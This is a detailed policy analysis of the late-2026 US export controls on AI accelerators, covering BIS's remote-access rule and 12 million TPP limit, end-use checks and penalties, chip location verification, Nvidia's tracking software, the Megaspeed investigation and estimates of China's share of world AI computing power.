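In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS did not say whether a cluster in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted renting for the largest training runs, but BIS never enforced it. Chinese companies therefore seemed able to rent thousands of H100s, although they could not legally buy them.

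BIS now maintains that the 2023 requirement already covered much of this trade. Holland & Knight explain that, in the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS interprets the word "for" in that requirement as covering any restricted company that paid for the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

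The word "for" is broad enough to support BIS's reading. In guidance dated May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also reminded exporters that the requirement was still in force, but added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the new rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years. A company accused of breaking the 2023 requirement could reasonably argue that it could not have been expected to know that the loophole was already illegal.

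### The 12 million TPP limit

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2026, took effect on 19 November. It requires a seller to get a licence to send advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those that are based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS counts the computing power these companies can use, not the data centre's total. No licence exceptions apply, and officials review applications case by case.

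National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | Quantity that exceeds 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips, or five 72-chip cabinets |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips, or four 72-chip cabinets |

The limit is low for a data centre, but it still allows substantial training runs. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s need only a little over one megawatt. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company renting 757 H800s could repeat that run in about five months without taking the data centre over the limit.

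BIS also adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Digital links count, even without a dedicated cable between the sites. Suppose a Japanese cloud company rents 400 H100s in Osaka to a Shanghai start-up and 500 in Fukuoka to a Beijing one. That is 6.3 million TPP in Osaka and 7.9 million in Fukuoka, each within the limit. If the company's software moves jobs between the two sites, the combined 14.2 million exceeds the limit, and a dealer needs a licence for the next server it sends to either. The cloud company could get back under the limit by renting 143 fewer chips to its Chinese customers or by running the sites separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers.

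A restricted company could respond by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well for running finished models, since separate clusters can answer separate users, but training one large model across them would be much harder. Operators are also subject to the 2023 requirement, which has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents 120 of the 200 H100s at a small site, it uses 60% of the computing power, and on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence from the start.

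### What the seller has to find out

"Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to obtain, and be able to produce, details of the data centre's own customer checks. Those checks must show whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. BIS included control to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about the restricted use unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping.

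The seller also has to consider what the customers do with the chips. BIS counts the computing power that a company from an unrestricted country receives if that company trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An Australian developer renting 1,000 H100s could therefore create a licensing problem for the data centre it rents from by selling a model to a Chinese retailer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to ask for this much information.

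### Recommendation systems and the 90-day deadline

BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows each user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security than other AI systems, and the exemption lets Chinese internet companies keep running them abroad. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting.

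According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, a system loses the exemption if it contains a model that can generate new content. This could disqualify a growing number of recommenders, since developers have begun to build them from language models. The condition is also hard to enforce, because the same accelerators can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and only someone with access to the programs or detailed logs could tell which they were doing.

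Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with "significant" computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Without one they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million TPP limit. The Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

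The deadline also has a weak legal basis. Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses a controlled item within a foreign country can count as a transfer, which may need a licence. That gives BIS a fairly good argument when an operator starts renting chips to a Chinese company after delivery. But an operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed how its chips are used. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition such an operator would break by continuing. The operator may still apply for a licence to avoid losing future chip supplies.

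### Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Since 19 November, sellers have also needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to these five countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It will judge each application by its effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation on enforcement. The rule sets no national ceiling like the one in the withdrawn quota rule. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

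A seller doesn't need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage, since Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for one. The 12 million TPP limit still applies to American-owned data centres abroad.

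The Vanguard USA reports that in the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. Comparing those figures could expose a warehouse full of dummy servers, which would use very little electricity, but it would not show who was renting real ones. The disclosures could still help Malaysian buyers, since BIS considers a country's cooperation when deciding on licences.

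Singapore's policy is not to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so an operator there could exceed the American limit without breaking Singaporean law, unless it also lied to its supplier. The Commerce Department has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. These threats matter more to exporting economies such as Singapore and Malaysia than a fine on one data centre would, but they could also make cooperation look like giving in to American pressure.

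The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has better terms, which BIS introduced in July 2026 and kept in the November rule. Most shipments of advanced accelerators there need a licence, but officials presume approval. Shipments need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on a BIS list of approved companies. Diversion risk alone does not easily explain these terms, since the UAE has been a known transit point for goods going to Russia. However, its government has negotiated security conditions and matching investments with Washington. Approved companies in the UAE must still observe the limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

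### Hidden customers and changes of use

A Chinese company could hide behind a tenant registered in Singapore with local directors and a plausible business. The tenant would tell the data centre who owned it, the data centre would tell the server dealer, and the dealer would keep that information for BIS. They may have no independent evidence of the ownership. The scheme would not need replica servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case, because an inspector would find every real server in place with the right serial number. The evidence would be in contracts, payments and logs of who used the machines.

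Changes of use are also easy to miss. Sellers must warn buyers that they will need permission if they later provide restricted companies with too much computing power. But an operator can reassign a thousand chips to a new customer within hours, and the dealer that sold them may never find out. The best argument for licensing some rentals instead of refusing them all is that an operator can cut off a customer just as quickly, whereas a chip that has reached Shenzhen is hard to recover.

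BIS applies the rule even to operators with no American owners or staff, because it claims authority over the chips themselves. In practice, its leverage over such an operator is the ability to block future chip purchases. That threat matters most to a company that plans to expand every year. It matters less to one that has filled its data center and doesn't plan to grow, at least until its chips wear out or become outdated.

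The rule also burdens lawful users. The licence requirement covers controlled hardware "destined to" a data centre that exceeds the limit, including hardware that Chinese customers will not use. If the rule is read literally, a hospital renting space in the Osaka data centre might have to wait for a US licence before its own new server could arrive. Operators can avoid this by refusing all Chinese customers, including small ones whose use the rule allows. Many probably will, because they would lose less money by turning away one customer than by having a shipment of chips delayed.

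### The remote-access bill

BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle its authority by extending the 2018 export control act to the use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. WilmerHale thinks BIS's support for the bill implies that it believed it needed the new power, which makes its decision to act without it more vulnerable in court. BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule also weakens its position. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

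The bill would give BIS a power but set no limit in TPP, so BIS would still have to write a regulation. The rule does set a limit, but it applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip. According to National Law Review, it therefore does not cover data centres inside the United States. Under this rule, a Chinese company can rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without raising the licence question that renting them in Malaysia would raise.

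American authorities can monitor a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one abroad, and they can subpoena its records, but the computing power is the same in both places. A law that covered remote access directly could close that gap and would also give BIS a sounder basis for controlling operators whose use has not changed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

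## Inspections, tracking and penalties

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million in each of the two years before. The whole sum would buy about 780 servers with eight H200s each. BIS has fewer than 600 employees to write the rules, review licence applications and investigate violations. They cover every controlled product, including aircraft parts, machine tools and chemicals, so only part of their time goes to chips.

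### End-use checks

In an end-use check, an American official visits a buyer to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. Some visits take place before BIS grants a licence and others after delivery. BIS completed about 1,500 checks across all products in fiscal 2023. It posts about a dozen export control officers abroad and also sends agents from the United States on short trips. In 2024, one officer in Singapore covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

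Nobody publishes a count of exported accelerators, because most sales needed no licence until November 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a little under half were outside the United States, as CSIS's figures for early 2025 suggest, the stock abroad was roughly 9 million. If a tenth of the 1,500 checks concerned accelerators and each covered 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would see 150,000 a year, or less than 2% of the stock abroad.

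Inspecting a small sample of sites can still be useful if officials choose them well, since the largest alleged smuggling schemes relied on a few big buyers. But the rows of dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro indictment suggest that inspectors can be fooled even at the right site.

BIS can punish a buyer for obstructing an end-use check. In 2024, it added a company to its Entity List for diverting goods to Russia and for evasive behaviour that prevented such checks or made them inaccurate (Federal Register, *additions and revisions of entities to the entity list*). Officials therefore don't always need to find the missing goods before cutting off a buyer.

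### Why China has to agree

Under international law, a government needs the host country's permission to carry out inspections on its territory. China refused all inspections of computers until 1998. Under a 2004 understanding, the Chinese commerce ministry arranges visits and accompanies the inspectors. The buyer therefore knows about a visit in advance, and the ministry can delay it without formally refusing.

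Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. Beijing soon allowed more visits, and by that December BIS had taken about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

The threat worked because both the companies and their government wanted the companies to have American goods. But Beijing has itself been limiting purchases of AI accelerators, so the ministry that has to approve the inspection may not mind if a Chinese internet company loses its supply of H200s, even though the company would.

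### Do penalties exceed the gain?

The largest export-control penalties fell on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had sold American technology to Iran. In 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $892 million. BIS later found that it had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned it from buying American parts. The ban stopped ZTE's main operations within weeks, which no fine had come close to doing. In 2018 ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion.

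Three more recent settlements involved American companies and sales to China:

| Company and year | Goods and buyer | Value of the sales | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard disk drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools for the National University of Defense Technology | $45 million | $140 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines for SMIC | $126 million | $252 million |

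Cadence and Applied Materials paid penalties larger than their revenue from the sales. Seagate paid a penalty of about 27% of its revenue from Huawei, although BIS said this was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit from those sales.

A penalty larger than the profit deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. BIS can generally fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. If the seller's profit is half of the sale price, the maximum fine is four times the profit, and breaking the law is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below one in four. If the fine is about twice the profit, as in Seagate's case, breaking the law is profitable when the chance is below about one in two. The risk of prison and of losing export privileges makes violations less attractive to executives.

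None of the three companies sold AI accelerators. The criminal cases over accelerators have mostly targeted individuals and small intermediaries. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). They also reported an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. This seems inconsistent with the Biden administration's settlement with Seagate. Eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, while Cadence and Applied Materials together paid about $390 million. Commerce was probably comparing something other than total penalties.

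Congress may also reward people who report violations. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Tips have started many diversion cases, so the rewards could be worth the cost. But a smuggler's shell company often has no assets to pay a fine, so the largest rewards would come from reporting companies that can pay.

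### How a chip can prove where it is

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a cheaper way to check where chips are in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

Each chip holds a secret key, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature, while the server measures how long the exchange takes. The signature identifies the chip. Because the number is random, the chip's owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

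The maximum distance between the chip and the server is

d = v × (t − p) / 2

where v is the signal's speed, t is the total time, and p is the time the chip needs to sign. Dividing by two accounts for the signal going both ways. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so if t is 20 milliseconds and the signing time is negligible, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.02 / 2 = 2,000 km. A radio or laser link through the air would be about 50% faster, so a cautious inspector would assume a limit of 3,000 km.

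Suppose the server is in Singapore. A 20-millisecond reply does not quite rule out China, because a signal over fibre could reach the southern tip of Hainan, just under 2,000 km away, and return in that time. A 5-millisecond reply puts the chip within 500 km over fibre, or 750 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, which rules out China. A chip in a data centre across the border in Johor could easily reply that quickly, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds by any route.

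A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the reply arrive faster than light could carry it. Delays, including those caused by network congestion, make the chip seem farther away than it is. This may cause a false alarm, but it cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle, so an inspector using several servers can narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

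The key is the weak point because someone could extract it from a chip, put it in another device in Malaysia, and send the chip to China. Extracting keys would take skilled work on each chip, unless a design flaw exposed many keys at once.

A chip also can't answer unless it is running and connected. Chips often spend weeks or months in boxes before anyone installs them, as Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026. Others fail or run on networks that their owners deliberately keep offline. If 1% of a million exported chips did not answer in a given month, inspectors would know where to look for those 10,000 chips but would still have to check them in person.

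Confirming a chip's location also does not identify its user, so servers in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every location check.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence that can report where chips are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program that reads data from the chips in its servers and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia developed the technology to estimate locations from this data and network delays.

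On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use the software. The software then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is at most a few per cent of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

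The software works on Hopper chips such as the H100, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can use cryptography to prove that they are genuine and correctly configured. Most of the hardware in the American smuggling cases was Hopper or older. A smuggler would have no reason to install the software, so its value depends on Nvidia refusing further supplies to customers that don't use it.

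### Objections from Beijing and from engineers

In July 2025, China's internet regulator raised "backdoor" risks with Nvidia: a chip that reports its location could also report other information or accept a command to shut down. A basic location check returns only a signed number, but the buyer of a complex American chip cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. Even if it does nothing else, its regular exchanges with a foreign server would show which sites were active.

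Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building in backdoors or "kill switches" would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s in which researchers found serious flaws. His argument is strong against a remote shutdown, which an attacker could use to disable a whole data centre, but much weaker against a location check. Nvidia itself now requires some customers to run such a check, although as removable software and not as part of the chip.

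An industry group that included Nvidia also objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland. Measuring the delay is routine engineering, but keeping keys secret in millions of chips and following up on chips that stop responding would be harder. Nobody has tried either at that scale for export control.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* explains that companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, and that Commerce would study further safeguards. The proposed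 study gives Beijing some reason to suspect that more requirements will follow location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

The version that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill seems more flexible. Eastland describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so a company might be able to comply with software like Nvidia's. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, but both chambers still have to pass the bill. If the 180-day deadline survives and the president signs the bill in late December, the requirement would begin around the end of June 2027. Chips already abroad would not need the feature unless Commerce or their makers found a way to add it.

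### Megaspeed before the scandal

The most prominent test of these methods is the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At the server prices in the smuggling cases, that would buy roughly 90,000 to 130,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide. American and Singaporean investigators suspect that some of the hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls, and prosecutors have not announced charges against it.

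According to the departments' joint statement, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then a senior executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

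Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, testified that Nvidia had tried to check its chips at Megaspeed's sites and had come to think that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Yet Huang had earlier said publicly that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". He also told Bloomberg in November 2025, five months after the halt, that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. Asked about this in the Senate, he said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed diverted chips, as Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports.

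A search that finds no diversion does not establish that there was none, particularly if the customer restricted the search. If a buyer refuses to open boxes, the seller has good reason to stop supplying that buyer and to be careful about its own statements to investors and the public.

Officials and legislators also gave warnings. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed on 13 October 2025 (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). More than a year later, BIS had still not added the company to the Entity List.

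### The dispute over the Entity List

The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang and that US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned senior officials about the reported affair in a classified memo. The memo stated the findings of a CIA report more strongly than the CIA had, according to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation "groundless". The reported affair matters for export control only if it affected what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed or told the government about it. Jensen Huang denies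 giving her sensitive information and says his business team managed the account.

Huang resigned on 12 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly questioned Nvidia's checks on its customers. He later said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days.

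The committee that decides on listings includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If State, Defense and the Treasury supported the listing, they could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. Bessent's account therefore makes sense only if the committee never voted on the listing or the Treasury had no vote. Commerce chairs the committee, so it may have been able to keep the case off the agenda.

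Commerce has not publicly explained the delay. Officials sometimes postpone a listing to keep an investigation secret from the suspect, but Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 visit. Officials may also have thought that Nvidia's halt had solved the immediate problem, although it did not bind other suppliers. A general freeze on listings during the trade truce with China would also explain the delay, without any favour to Nvidia. BIS added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the bureau held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

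BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. That standard does not require proof of a crime, so BIS could have listed Megaspeed much earlier if it had seen such a risk. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. China's foreign ministry had already accused the United States of abusing export controls in the Megaspeed case (UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*).

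Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, also criticized the listing itself, pointing out that BIS had left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he argued, the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports the reply of a BIS spokesman, Thomas Wackman, that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now unlawful wherever the chip came from. BIS has the better argument for the best accelerators, because a separate foreign direct product rule covers them worldwide. McGuire's objection still applies to foreign-made chips below the performance thresholds, a gap identified in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

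### The return of Huang and the hearings

Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him on 23 November, hours before the Megaspeed listing. By then Trump had lobbied the board, and senior officials had given assurances that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The government was also conducting a criminal investigation in which it had subpoenaed Nvidia. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that prosecutors did not regard the company as a target, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

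On 1 December leaders of House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, one of the legislators present, said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "wilful blindness" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him*).

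Legislators interviewed Teter the next day. Huang had named him as the person responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them that he was not. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that Meeks concluded nobody had really been in charge. Nvidia says it has a team that works to keep its technology from bad actors. Two days earlier, it had announced a new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to Huang.

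Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had followed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. He blamed a long supply chain in which the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer".

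That description fits most of the known cases, in which Nvidia sold to a server maker and someone further down the supply chain broke the law. It fits Megaspeed less well, because Megaspeed called itself an Nvidia cloud partner and Nvidia had tried to inspect its sites.

Senators also wanted to question Lutnick. He had agreed to testify on 10 December but then appeared to withdraw, and Scott threatened to subpoena him.

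### Relying on the seller

BIS could not trace Megaspeed's chips from its own files. Nvidia needed no licence for most sales to Singapore and Malaysia, so the government had no list of them and had to ask the company. Nvidia's records cover what it sold directly, but its chips usually reach a data centre inside another manufacturer's servers, so investigators tracing the whole route also need records from server makers, distributors and the buyer, who may be lying. The new licence requirements for five countries will give BIS more of this information in advance, although exempt American companies will still compile their own monthly reports.

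Other regulators also rely on company records. Tax inspectors, for example, compare a company's returns with those of its banks, customers and employees. BIS could similarly check company records against electricity bills, customs data and findings from surprise visits, if it had the staff and if foreign governments cooperated.

Nvidia also helped to write the conditions for its own sales. According to a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed terms for selling H200s to China. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and they sent back edits. Teter joined a call with government agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. Regulators often consult an industry on proposed rules to learn what is practical, but these buyers were commenting on safeguards meant to constrain them, and American officials heard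 their views through Nvidia, which wanted the sale.

According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*, news reports in November 2026 said that Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, had contacted Commerce investigators about the Megaspeed inquiry. A company's lawyer might do so to provide records or to ask investigators to back off. House Democrats have opened a probe into whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry, and the messages between Nvidia and Commerce would be the best evidence.

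The government also has a large stake in Nvidia's success. It collects a quarter of the value of H200s sold to China, and it wants allies to buy American hardware. Trump wrote during the Senate hearing that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse", and he has acknowledged that falling share prices helped persuade him to support Huang's return. WKYU reports that Trump and Lutnick both have investments in Nvidia. None of this proves that anyone protected Megaspeed, but the officials who would have to restrict Nvidia's sales work for a president who fears that a fall in its shares would hurt the economy, so a penalty as damaging as the ban on ZTE seems very unlikely.

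Nvidia acted against Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company. It could act quickly because it had the sales records and access to the sites, and did not need agreement from any agency. The Fleet Intelligence software will give Nvidia still more information. Customers will be able to use it to show BIS where their chips are during an audit, but the data goes to Nvidia first. If Commerce accepts such software under the Chip Security Act, it could rely less on Nvidia by running the timing servers itself and receiving the signed replies directly.

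## What the restrictions have changed

Any claim about what export controls changed in China depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Chinese companies might have bought millions more Nvidia chips, or Beijing might have steered them towards Huawei anyway.

China's actual computing capacity is also poorly documented. Huawei built many of its accelerators from stockpiled foreign parts, so its sales overstate what Chinese factories can make. Smugglers do not report their shipments, and official trade records conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad appear in the host country's statistics rather than China's.

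### Shares of world AI computing

The most quoted national shares of AI computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gathered public reports of large AI clusters and added up their rated speeds by country. On that measure, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the world's performance in the United States in May 2025 and 15% in China, with Germany and France far behind, but the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the EU below 5%, but the bank drew on the same two sources, so its figure is not an independent check.

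In October 2026 Epoch AI published a different count, which tracks the chips themselves using customs records and estimates of domestic production. By that count, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the Chinese supply by route, in H100-equivalents:

| Route | Median estimate | Range |
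|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million is 14% of a world stock of 20 million, with a range of 9–24%. A companion article estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need and got about the same figure. The ranges are wide, so the two estimates may agree partly by luck.

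These estimates roughly agree when they count the same chips. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, or 9% of the world stock, close to Epoch AI's 10%. Legal purchases and Huawei's chips alone come to just under 6%, close to the "just over 5%" in Epoch AI's ownership data, which leaves out smuggled chips and China's smaller chipmakers. So Chinese companies openly own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, have about 10% in China and can use perhaps 14%, including rented chips.

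China's share of computing capacity is larger when measured in electricity than in operations, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11% in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to provide the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. The site has 7% of the computing power of the largest American AI data centre.

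Export controls do not explain the EU's small share, because the caps on 17 of its members never took effect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the decline of older computing powers such as Germany to the dominance of large American companies. *Europe 2031* assumes that Europe will have about 5% of the total in 2031.

None of these counts lists Russia separately. The Yandex, Sberbank and Indian-supplied accelerators that researchers have traced are equivalent to about 9,400 H100s, or 0.05% of the world stock. Russia's true share could be several times higher and still be far below 1%.

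Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that world computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that could not add any chips for a year because of restrictions would lose 70% of its share of that capacity.

### Huawei's output

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's projected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, more than the whole world's stock at the end of 2025. That puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most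 favorable to Huawei.

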